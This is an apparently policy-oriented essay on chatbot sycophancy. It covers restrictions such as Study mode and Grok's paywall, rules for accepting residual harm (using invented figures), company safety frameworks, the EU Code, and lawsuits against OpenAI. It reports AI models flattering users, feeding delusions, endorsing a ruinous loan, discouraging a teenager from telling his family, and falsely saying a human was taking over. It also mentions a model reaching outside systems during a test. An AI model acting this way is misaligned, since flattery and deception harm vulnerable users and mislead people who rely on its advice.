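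ChatGPT for Teens is a small example of a safer option that users can easily leave. A parent can schedule hours when new chats start in Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers. But a teenager can leave the mode by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message, and when testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment. Study mode therefore helps teenagers who want to learn but doesn't stop those who just want the answer. The testers were trying to get around it, so the result doesn't show how many teenagers would.

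### By payment

xAI tried restricting a harmful feature to paying customers in January 2026. People had been asking Grok, its chatbot, to undress the subjects of real photographs, including children, and researchers counted thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. By 9 January Grok was telling other users on X that only subscribers could generate and edit images.

According to TechSpot, the presumed reasoning for restricting image generation to subscribers is that they won't make anything they shouldn't, because X holds their names and card details. A price also reduces casual use, and the number of explicit deepfakes that Grok posted on X did fall noticeably. But the restriction covered only one way of using the tool. Gold, in *After 'Digital Undressing' Criticism, Elon Musk's Grok Limits Some Image Generation*, found that X's "edit image" button remained available and that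 non-subscribers could still make images in the separate Grok app. Some of the fall may therefore have come from users moving to places where fewer people could see the images.

The larger fault was using payment to decide who got access. Payment shows that someone has money and wants the feature, and a person determined to humiliate a former partner may want it very much. The limit does not help a woman whose photograph is undressed by a subscriber. Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* that lawmakers and victims called the limit "insulting" and "not effective". 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* argued that X was trying to make money from the abuse.

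On 14 January X announced measures to stop Grok undressing images of real people, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. Unlike the paywall, this ban was meant to stop the act itself, and it applied to subscribers too. But *'Among the worst we've seen'*, TechCrunch's report on tests that Common Sense Media ran until 22 January, said that paying subscribers could still edit real photographs to remove people's clothing.

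Unlike the baker, Grok's users intended the harm, so the case is closer to misuse than to an entangled flaw. The lesson about payment still applies to GPT-4o. OpenAI reduced the number of people exposed by keeping the model for subscribers only, but the people who paid were those who had missed it most.

### Treating adults as adults

One objection to all these restrictions is that adults should decide for themselves. OpenAI calls this principle "treating adults like adults", and its staff were arguing about it long before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, Replika was using an OpenAI model, and many of its users had fallen in love with their AI companions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some OpenAI employees thought this was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted.

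There is a good case for letting users choose. Most people who enjoy a warm or flirtatious chatbot come to no visible harm, and they know more about their own lives than a company can learn from a classifier. A company that restricts everyone to protect a few treats the majority as incompetent. To restrict only those few, it has to look for signs of illness in private conversations, and it will sometimes humiliate people by wrongly suspecting they are ill. A lonely person may also reasonably prefer a chatbot's company to none, even knowing the risk of dependence.

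The usual reply is that consent depends on judgement, and some of these harms damage judgement. A person who comes to believe that ChatGPT has revealed a secret mission can't weigh the risk of delusion, because the delusion seems to them like a discovery. Dependence is a less extreme case. According to The Decoder, OpenAI employees warned that erotic chat could lead to compulsive use and increasingly extreme content, and could displace real relationships. Kirk and colleagues found that people can come to want a chatbot more while liking it less, so continued use is poor evidence of continued consent.

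This reply supports overriding a user's choice only while there are signs that their judgement has failed. That is a reason to route the conversation to a more careful model, not to remove the chatbot's warmth for every adult. It is also a reason to ask users what they want while their judgement is sound. A user could decide in advance how the chatbot should behave if they stop sleeping or start talking to it all night, and name a friend for it to suggest contacting. The company could let users make the chatbot more cautious at once but wait a day before making it less so. The delay would be a small inconvenience to a settled user, and it would keep someone in the middle of a manic night from switching off the protection they had chosen.

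The baker, by contrast, needs the chatbot to tell him that the loan is a bad idea. His judgement is sound enough, but the chatbot has given him a false picture of his prospects, and he can't consent to a risk it has persuaded him isn't there. No limit on who may use the chatbot would help him, because he is a calm adult and possibly a subscriber.

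## How much remaining harm is acceptable, and in exchange for what?

A company that has retrained a model, tested it and limited who may use it will still expect some harm, which it must accept if it releases the model. Industries with a longer history of dangerous products have written rules for deciding how much harm to accept, but those rules lead to different decisions when applied to the same chatbot.

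Suppose a warm chatbot has 500,000 users (all figures here are invented). Each quarter it seriously harms 4 in 10,000 of them, for example by feeding a delusion or encouraging a ruinous loan. The company has built a franker replacement that would seriously harm 1 in 10,000 a quarter. Some users depend on the current model, so withdrawing it would cause one-time serious harm to 8 in 10,000 users.

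### Four rules for the same chatbot

| Standard | Rule | Present model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | Release nothing that would harm more than a set share of users, here 2 in 10,000 a quarter | Fails | Passes |
| No worse than now | Release a new version only if it does no more harm than the current one | Escapes the test | Passes |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Keep reducing harm until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth | Fails | Passes if no reasonable step would improve it |
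| Benefits outweigh residual risk | Reduce the risk first, then accept the rest only if users gain more than they lose | Fails | Depends on evidence of benefit |

A company can set a ceiling on harm before it has a popular model to defend. In arguing for fixed tiers of risk, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) says that defining an "unacceptable" level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. But the rule doesn't help the company choose where to set the ceiling. If it were 5 in 10,000 users, the present model would pass, and the company could keep it instead of releasing the replacement. The ceiling also needs an exception for withdrawing a model. Switching models would harm 9 in 10,000 users in the first quarter, including those harmed by the replacement, so a ceiling that covered every decision would prevent the company from withdrawing the model that exceeds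 it.

Comparing a new version with the current one is the easiest rule to apply, because an A/B test already does this. But it also lets harm increase gradually. If the company's tests can't detect a 10% rise, five updates that each raise the rate of harm by 10% would take it from 4 to 6.4 in 10,000 without failing a test. OpenAI's return to GG in April 2025 had a related weakness, since GG only had to be better than HH.

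Under British safety law, employers must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal set the test in a 1949 coal-mining case: an employer has to reduce a risk unless the money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction. The present model fails this test because a much safer replacement is ready. If another month of retraining would halve the replacement's rate of harm, sparing 25 people a quarter, the company would have to do that too, unless the money, time and trouble were grossly disproportionate. The test is weak if lost subscriptions count as a cost, because the company would then have to do less about the flattery the more users enjoyed it.

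ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and then reduce the risks, preferably through safer design and otherwise through protective measures and warnings. A manufacturer may argue that a device's benefits outweigh a risk only if the risk still fails the criteria and can't practicably be reduced further. The benefits that count are those to patients' health, their care and public health, so a manufacturer can't use revenue to justify a risk.

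US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on approving new medical devices also covers how likely the benefits are, how long they would last, how certain the evidence is, what other treatments exist and how much risk patients would accept. The FDA has separate guidance for devices already in use, where a recall can leave patients without a device they need.

The present model fails the medical rule whatever its benefits, because the company can reduce the risk by switching. The replacement might pass, but the company would need evidence that it benefits users. High ratings wouldn't be enough, since Kirk and colleagues found no emotional or social benefit from the more engaging versions. Doctors also usually tell patients about side effects beforehand, whereas few chatbot users learn that excessive agreement is one.

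### What companies have written down

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework for holding back a dangerous model. The frameworks mainly address catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. None sets in advance a level of sycophancy or emotional reliance that would stop a release.

| Company | Sycophancy and emotional reliance | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
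| OpenAI | Tests, with no published score that would stop a release | No tiers yet; mainly monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind | No threshold in its framework | An exploratory threshold for misuse at severe scale |
| Anthropic | Tests, with no threshold in its main policy | Covered in a separate framework with tiers of capability |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the EU's Code and a Californian law, deals with severe harm, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses in a single incident. The invented chatbot harms 800 people a year, but in separate incidents. OpenAI sets three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological and similar weapons, and loss of human control. It sets none for harmful manipulation, which it describes mainly as influence operations and election interference. It calls its approach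 to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. For an entangled flaw, that would mean looking for the harm after users had already been exposed to it.

OpenAI had moved manipulation out of its older *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing HH. According to Fortune (2025), it planned to rely on its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring. The old category therefore seems to have been aimed at propagandists, and it would probably have missed HH's flattery. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, but the trigger was a model that had reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test.

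Two practices in OpenAI's governance framework would suit a warm chatbot. Staff write down why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable change would invalidate that reasoning. They have also treated a model as having crossed a threshold when they couldn't rule it out, even without direct evidence. If OpenAI had applied the second practice to HH, it would have delayed the launch until someone could explain the testers' unease.

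OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 describes tests that use long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI introduced these tests shortly before GPT-5.3 Instant. The main score is the share of replies that don't break OpenAI's policies, and the card compares new models with earlier ones. Readers could use these scores to check that a new model is no worse than the last, but the card doesn't set a maximum share of replies that may break policy. OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat personality problems as reasons to block a launch didn't include a number either.

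Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to setting a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. The framework treats this as misuse, so it covers cases where someone exploits the model. Under the framework, a model is acceptable if it reaches none of the levels, although Google has other safety practices for lesser harms. For biological and similar weapons, Google also tracks a lower level of significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation, where one would be most useful for a chatbot like the invented one.

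A study by Google DeepMind (2026) offers a better starting point. Researchers randomly assigned people to a comparison group without AI or to a model with or without explicit steering, and measured their attitudes before and after. They studied how often the models' responses were manipulative and how well the manipulation worked. Frequency matters more for an entangled flaw, because the chatbot misleads the baker without being told to.

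Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. The policy once committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment because if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. It now publishes a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the benefits justify the risks. If its argument relies mainly on the risk rivals would create anyway, its board and an oversight trust must also approve.

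In effect, Anthropic replaced a ceiling on risk with a test of benefits. Its reason for doing so is weaker for sycophancy, because a company that makes its chatbot franker immediately protects its own users, whatever its rivals do. Google's framework also allows comparison with other companies' models. If other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. If every company reasoned this way about flattery, each could use the others' chatbots to justify releasing its own.

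Anthropic covers manipulation in a separate compliance framework, published in December 2025, which sorts models into tiers by capability. Capability tiers fit poorly here because a chatbot can endorse a bad loan without being a skilled persuader.

Coverage is thinner among other developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares eight developers and lists frameworks for Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. xAI's framework of August 2025 allows deployment only if a model is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure that Shi and colleagues used. This threshold is lenient, and it misses flattery that doesn't contradict what the model otherwise treats as true.

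### What the EU's Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter for the most capable models. Companies that sign up must set their criteria for judging a risk before they assess it, but they choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

1. The company identifies the systemic risks, roughly those with large effects across the EU, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is.
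2. It defines measurable tiers for each risk in terms of what models can do. It may add their tendencies or estimates of harm, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached.
3. It applies these criteria with a safety margin, to allow for weak tests, later changes and safeguards that fail.
4. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it restricts, withholds or recalls the model as necessary, adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

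The company also gives the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and the Code requires tiers for it. The definition covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Part of it fits sycophancy rather well, since it stresses long exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect. But a chatbot that tells each user what they want to hear isn't acting strategically or targeting anyone. A company could fairly conclude that ordinary flattery falls outside the definition, unless someone used it to steer people towards a particular end.

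A company could also assess sycophancy as a risk to public mental health, which the Code lists among the risks to consider. Under the Code, having more users can increase a risk. For a risk outside the four, the company may use criteria other than tiers if tiers don't suit it, such as the rate of bad replies to people in distress. However, the Code counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most capable models. Small, old models flatter people too, so a company could reasonably argue for leaving sycophancy out.

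OpenAI's published framework has no tiers for manipulation, although the Code calls for them. The published document is a summary of the full version that the AI Office receives, so the omission doesn't prove a breach.

The Code also contains a version of the no-worse rule. A company can publish less about a model that is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. A model already on sale when the chapter appeared can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to doubt its safety. This could lower the standard for a new model simply because the older one is familiar.

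### Adding up the cases

The companies' frameworks and the Code offer little help with harm that comes from removal itself. For the invented chatbot, the present model harms 200 people a quarter and the replacement 50, so switching saves 150. Removal harms 400 people once. The time until switching has prevented more harm than it caused is:

400 ÷ (200 − 50) = 2.7 quarters

| Total people harmed after | Keep the present model | Replace it now |
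|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 200 | 450 |
| 2 quarters | 400 | 500 |
| 3 quarters | 600 | 550 |
| 4 quarters | 800 | 600 |

Replacing the model looks like a mistake for the first six months but proves worthwhile during the third quarter. A company that reviewed the decision after three months would see 250 extra cases and might bring the old model back.

The result depends heavily on how much safer the replacement is. If the replacement harmed 3 in 10,000 people a quarter instead of 1, switching would prevent only 50 cases a quarter and take two years to break even. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for about 15 months, so a company might expect to retire the present model before the two years were up.

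But if the company will retire the model sooner or later, waiting only postpones the 400 cases caused by removal. With the original figures, replacing the model now leads to 600 cases over the year, while keeping it for a year and then removing it leads to 1,200. Each quarter of delay adds 150 cases. Replacement starts to prevent more cases than it causes in the third quarter, but that matters only to a company that might otherwise keep the model indefinitely. Delay can still be worthwhile if the company uses it to make removal gentler, but one extra quarter is justified only if it cuts the harm of removal from 8 in 10,000 users to below 5. Do and colleagues' evidence on practical help is too weak for the company to count on that, and some users will become more dependent in the meantime.

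### What the sum leaves out

The sum treats all serious harms as equal and interchangeable, so a suicide and a failed business would count as one case each. It would also allow 400 people to suffer from the removal so that others are spared, and someone who had relied on the chatbot for a year could fairly ask why they should suffer for other people's benefit. The company encouraged the dependence, so it owes these users more than evidence that removal reduces total harm, even if removal is right.

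Adding small pleasures to the sum makes this problem worse. Suppose each user enjoys 40 pleasant evenings with the chatbot in a quarter, and the company decides that 100,000 such evenings offset one serious harm. The users' 20 million evenings would then exactly offset the present model's 200 cases. Nobody can measure that exchange rate, and one that valued evenings slightly more would justify almost any popular product.

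Larger benefits also count, but only those the replacement can't supply. If the present model helps 60 people a quarter through a crisis and the replacement would help 40, the company may credit the present model with 20. The net benefit of switching then drops from 150 to 130 a quarter, and switching breaks even later, at the start of the fourth quarter. Crediting all 60 would be wrong because the replacement would also help 40. Courts make a similar comparison when they ask whether a product had a safer alternative design.

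The company may not know what caused the cases it counts. Some of the 200 people would have become ill or lost their money with any chatbot, or with none. The company doesn't have to work out the cause of each case, because it can assign users to the two models at random and compare the rates of harm. By the formula for rollouts, about 44,000 users in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 4 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000. But the comparison would miss harm the company never hears about, such as the loss of the baker's house.

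The company's staff usually make the estimates, choose the rule and apply it, and the company's income depends on the answer. Users have a better claim than the company to accept risks to themselves, but they need to know the rates of harm first, and they can't accept risks on behalf of a partner or child. For medical devices, a regulator reviews the manufacturer's judgment. A chatbot company could at least publish its rule and estimates before it decides, and invite challenges from clinicians and users, including people harmed by the model and people who fear losing it.

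### Should a company accept any of it?

A company that accepted no serious harm would have to reject the replacement as well as the present model. Its users would then have no chatbot, or would use a competitor's chatbot that flatters them more. Most products used by half a million people seriously harm someone at some point. A person can reasonably accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 a quarter for something that matters to them, as people do when they drive or take a medicine. On this view, a company that explains the risk and keeps reducing it wrongs nobody by releasing the model.

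One argument for refusing to ship is that the company profits from the behaviour that causes the harm. A drug maker earns nothing from a rash, but a chatbot company gains return visits and subscriptions when its model agrees with users, even though that agreement seriously harms some of them. Those users haven't accepted the risk, because they don't notice the flattery. And once the company knows that the present model harms about 200 people a quarter, it can't call further cases accidents.

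This argument is decisive against the present model, because the company would be leaving in harm it could remove, just to keep the model popular. The argument is weaker against the replacement if the company has looked hard for something safer and told users what it knows. But at the replacement's rate of harm, a product with 800 million users would seriously harm 80,000 of them every quarter. Its maker would also have far less excuse for calling the next reduction in harm too expensive, because it could spread the cost of a month's retraining over 1,600 times as many users as the invented company.

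## What do courts and regulators hold companies responsible for?

A company that decides a remaining harm is acceptable may have to defend that decision in court. Most of the lawsuits over chatbots are in the United States, where state product liability law lets people sue the maker of a product that injured them. By early December 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits and separate suits by ten states. No court seems to have decided yet whether sycophancy makes a chatbot defective.

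### When is a design defective?

A product has a design defect if every copy is dangerous in the same avoidable way. Most American courts apply a risk-utility test, which weighs the danger of the design against its usefulness. Many states also require the injured person to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the maker could practically have sold at the time.

California, where most of the private suits are, is more favourable to the people suing. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. They can also win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the company proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. To weigh these, the jury considers how likely and serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and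 what consumers would have lost with it.

A company's lost sales carry little weight in this comparison. The franker replacement for the invented chatbot with 500,000 users would spare 150 people serious harm each quarter. If a jury valued each case at $100,000, the harm prevented would be worth $15 million. Retraining would cost $2 million, and users would lose enjoyment worth $5 million. The replacement would prevent more than twice as much harm as it cost, so the present model would be defective. If the company could also count $10 million in lost profits, the cost would rise to $17 million and the present model would pass. But the American Law Institute, whose summary of product liability law many courts follow, excludes lost corporate earnings from the test. Juries rarely do these sums explicitly, but their reasoning should follow the same lines.

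Popularity is still some evidence that a product is useful, and the institute takes consumers' range of choice into account. A company would have to show that the flawed model gives users something a safer one can't, and if the safer model is just as warm, users lose only the flattery.

A less sycophantic version of the same chatbot makes a good alternative design, because both sides can run the two versions on the same prompts. OpenAI released GPT-5, which behaved far better than GPT-4o when Kirgis and colleagues tested both with simulated delusional users. This comparison is most useful to someone harmed by GPT-4o between August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI offered both models. Someone harmed earlier would have to show that OpenAI could have built a similar model sooner.

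An earlier version avoids that difficulty, since the company has already sold it. OpenAI went back from HH to GG in about a day, which shows the switch was practical. But GG was sycophantic too, so a person harmed by HH would also have to show that GG would not have harmed them.

Courts differ on whether a jury may hear about improvements a company made after the injury. Federal courts generally don't allow this evidence as proof of a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make their products safer. They can allow it as proof that a safer design was feasible, if the company disputes this. California's Supreme Court has allowed such evidence since 1974 in strict liability cases, where a company is liable for a defect even if it was careful. In such a case in California, a plaintiff could therefore use GPT-5 as evidence that GPT-4o was defective.

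Companies also have a duty to warn users about dangers that the company knows or should know of and that users wouldn't recognise. ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes, but the baker gets no warning that it tends to take his side. That danger isn't obvious, since participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues often mistook endorsement for objectivity. A warning usually doesn't excuse a company that could reasonably have removed the danger, and it would do little for someone who is already delusional.

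Product liability law would probably not help the baker in any case. Courts generally limit it to injuries and damage to property, and he has only lost money. He would have to argue that the company misled him.

### Is a chatbot a product?

McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that courts treated software as a service for decades and settled most disputes through the user agreement. When people sued social media companies, the courts also didn't regard ideas, information or images as products. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a lawyer's commentary in the National Law Review, reports that OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service". If the courts agree, the strict liability claims will fail. People could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

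A company also faces legal risks if its AI model is treated as a service. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance sued OpenAI over someone's use of ChatGPT to conduct a legal case without a lawyer, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The insurer treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services and accuses it of practising law without a licence.

The best-known ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with a Character.AI character. The company argued that its chatbot was a service and that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. She treated the app as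 a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' free speech rights, but she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Tech Justice Law Project, a campaign group that represents families in these cases, goes too far when it reads the ruling as deciding that a chatbot's output isn't protected speech. Conway also didn't decide whether the chatbot was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning. Her ruling doesn't bind judges in California.

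Sycophancy is hard to classify under Conway's distinction between design and ideas. A trained tendency to agree with almost everyone looks like design, while advice to a particular baker to take out a loan looks more like an idea. People suing over sycophancy therefore have good reason to present results from thousands of conversations as well as their own.

Developers would also have a weak argument here if they claimed that there is no design to blame because nobody can trace a particular reply to particular programming. OpenAI itself attributed HH's flattery to changes in its training, and a jury can compare two versions of a model without knowing how either works inside.

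A European Union directive defines software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

### What the families allege

The families suing OpenAI make serious allegations about how it decided to launch GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI has not yet had to answer them at trial.

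Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* brings claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. They allege that Altman brought the launch forward to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, they also allege that OpenAI knew that "capturing users' emotional reliance meant market dominance". They note that its valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion after the launch. This shows how much OpenAI had to gain from a successful model, but not how much of the increase came from emotional reliance.

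Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). One plaintiff, Jacob Irwin, spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities after developing a theory of faster-than-light travel with ChatGPT. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately made the chatbot sycophantic, knowing that some users would become depressed or psychotic, and gave no warning (Tech Justice Law Project, *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2025).

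The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains the most detailed allegations about testing. Lines alleges that Altman overruled the safety team and cut months of testing to one week. He quotes an employee who said that staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe".

If Lines is right, OpenAI was careless, but he would still have to connect the missing weeks of testing to his injury. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy even in April 2025, so several more weeks of the same tests might not have detected GPT-4o's flattery. The families' case would be stronger if they could show that OpenAI had refused to run a proposed test for sycophancy or emotional reliance.

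The internal warnings about HH are better documented, but they came nearly a year after the original launch. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, 13 days before OpenAI began releasing HH, so the update can't have harmed him. The warnings could still help his parents show how OpenAI treated its testers' doubts.

Some of the alleged defects have little to do with sycophancy. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), Zane Shamblin's parents claim that ChatGPT falsely told their son it was handing the conversation to a human. A jury could judge whether that was a defect without deciding how agreeable a chatbot should be.

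### How OpenAI answers

OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also blamed his misuse of the product (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025).

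OpenAI's best argument is about causation. A person already at risk might have died without ChatGPT, and transcripts and counts of similar cases can't rule that out. But an earlier illness doesn't automatically defeat a claim, because a company can be liable if its product was a substantial factor in the harm. The referrals don't settle the question either, because ChatGPT also discouraged Adam from telling his family. Misuse is a weaker defence, because companies have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI was already testing its models on questions about suicide.

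In a separate suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Lack of knowledge may work as a defence when the harm comes from one user's secret plan, but it would be weaker when the harm comes from a model's general tendency to flatter, because a company can measure that before launch.

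### Where the cases stand

| Case or investigation | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, August 2025 | A teenager's suicide | Grouped with the other California suits, although the Raines opposed this |
| Coordinated California suits | Suicides, delusions and other psychological harm | 33 suits before one San Francisco judge, with the product question unresolved |
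| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, December 2025 | Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide | Proceeding in federal court |
| Subpoena from 42 attorneys general, June 2026 | Records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects | OpenAI says it is cooperating |
| Suit by Florida, June 2026 | Consumer protection | Pending |
| Suits by eight other states, October 2026 | Safety claims, children, sycophancy and dependence | Pending in eight state courts |
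| Suit by California, November 2026 | Security of advanced models | Pending |

The Superior Court of California (2026) ordered that the private suits be coordinated. The coordinated proceeding began with 12 cases in February (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the families' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) gives a figure of 33. The growth shows that more families are finding lawyers, but it doesn't show that chatbots are becoming more dangerous.

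In April, the federal judge in the Lyons case refused to pause the suit while a state court considers whether ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's killing of his mother. He doubted that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal, 2026). His ruling was about where the dispute should proceed, not whether OpenAI was at fault.

### What the states are claiming

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main claim is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they weren't, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependence. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Arizona also challenges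 the chatbot's design. OpenAI points to its safeguards and says it continues to strengthen them.

When a behaviour users like also causes harm, consumer protection law is in some ways a better fit than product liability law. A state that accuses a company of deception doesn't have to propose an alternative design or prove what caused a particular death. The states also allege financial harm, such as harm from poor tax advice, which is closer to the baker's loss. But a deception claim depends on what the company told people, so a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less, without changing the model. The eight states share lawyers, and their suits contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent assessments of the evidence.

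California's suit against OpenAI is about cybersecurity incidents and the testing of advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It isn't evidence about flattery, though the complaint sounds similar when the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, writes that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

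The June subpoena could reveal more about launch decisions than any of these complaints. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served it on behalf of the 42 states. Tech Times reports that it covers user engagement and retention as well as sycophancy, so the records could show whether OpenAI knew that more flattering versions brought people back more often. A subpoena demands documents, so it doesn't mean the states have found wrongdoing.

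### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users it isn't human | At the start and at least every three hours | When a reasonable person could be misled |
| Suicide and self-harm | A procedure for detecting signs and referring users to crisis services | A published procedure, including referrals to crisis services |
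| Extra rules for known minors | None | Break reminders at least every three hours, and measures against sexual content |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

Neither law limits how much a chatbot may agree with its user. A companion chatbot could endorse every plan the baker had and still comply, as long as it gave the required notices and responded to any talk of suicide.

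It is also unclear how far the laws apply to general assistants. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT could fall within that definition. If it does, and if separate chats count as one continuing interaction, its break reminders for teenagers may not meet the law's requirements, because they seem to depend on the length of a single chat.

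Regulators have mostly relied on older or more general laws. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner, Luka, €5 million in 2025 for breaches that included inadequate age checks. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025, but this kind of inquiry only gathers information.

### Does liability lead to earlier withdrawal?

In theory, lawsuits should make a company withdraw a harmful model sooner. Each month of delay adds to the number of people who could sue, and once the company knows about the harm, the delay counts against it. Executives may also be sued personally. The Florida Attorney General's Office has named Altman as a defendant, alleging that he personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment.

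OpenAI's record gives this theory limited support. It withdrew HH after public ridicule, months before the Raines sued. It kept GPT-4o available for more than five months after their suit and for three months after the seven suits filed in November 2025. OpenAI may have retired the model partly because of the litigation, but it had other reasons too.

Companies have been quicker to add safeguards. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raines sued, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors while facing claims from families. Politicians and the press were also pressuring both companies, so we can't tell from the timing how much the lawsuits mattered.

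Liability also gives companies a stronger reason to withdraw a model quickly than to do it gently. Families can sue over a death linked to a model that stayed in use, but someone who grieves for a retired companion is unlikely to be compensated. In the invented example, the company could face claims from the 200 people harmed each quarter if it keeps the model, but few from the 400 harmed if it removes it.

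Liability deters a company less when it has little money. Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026, so families with outstanding claims may recover little. The California litigation could also last for years, and the people who approved GPT-4o may have changed jobs before it ends.

### Does it discourage testing?

The same lawsuits give companies a reason not to look for harm. The commentary in the National Law Review predicts that families' lawyers will demand internal safety evaluations, records of adversarial testing and messages about known risks. Punitive damages usually depend on what the company knew, although compensation for a defective design doesn't in a strict liability case. In California, courts can award punitive damages for conscious disregard of people's safety. A company that measures sycophancy, finds a lot of it and launches anyway has therefore created evidence against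 itself.

In an experiment the economist Kip Viscusi reported in 2000, nearly 500 people eligible for jury service tended to favour harsher punitive damages against companies that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. A chatbot company that published estimates like those for the invented chatbot could face the same reaction from jurors. But Viscusi's participants judged written scenarios about more familiar products, not real cases.

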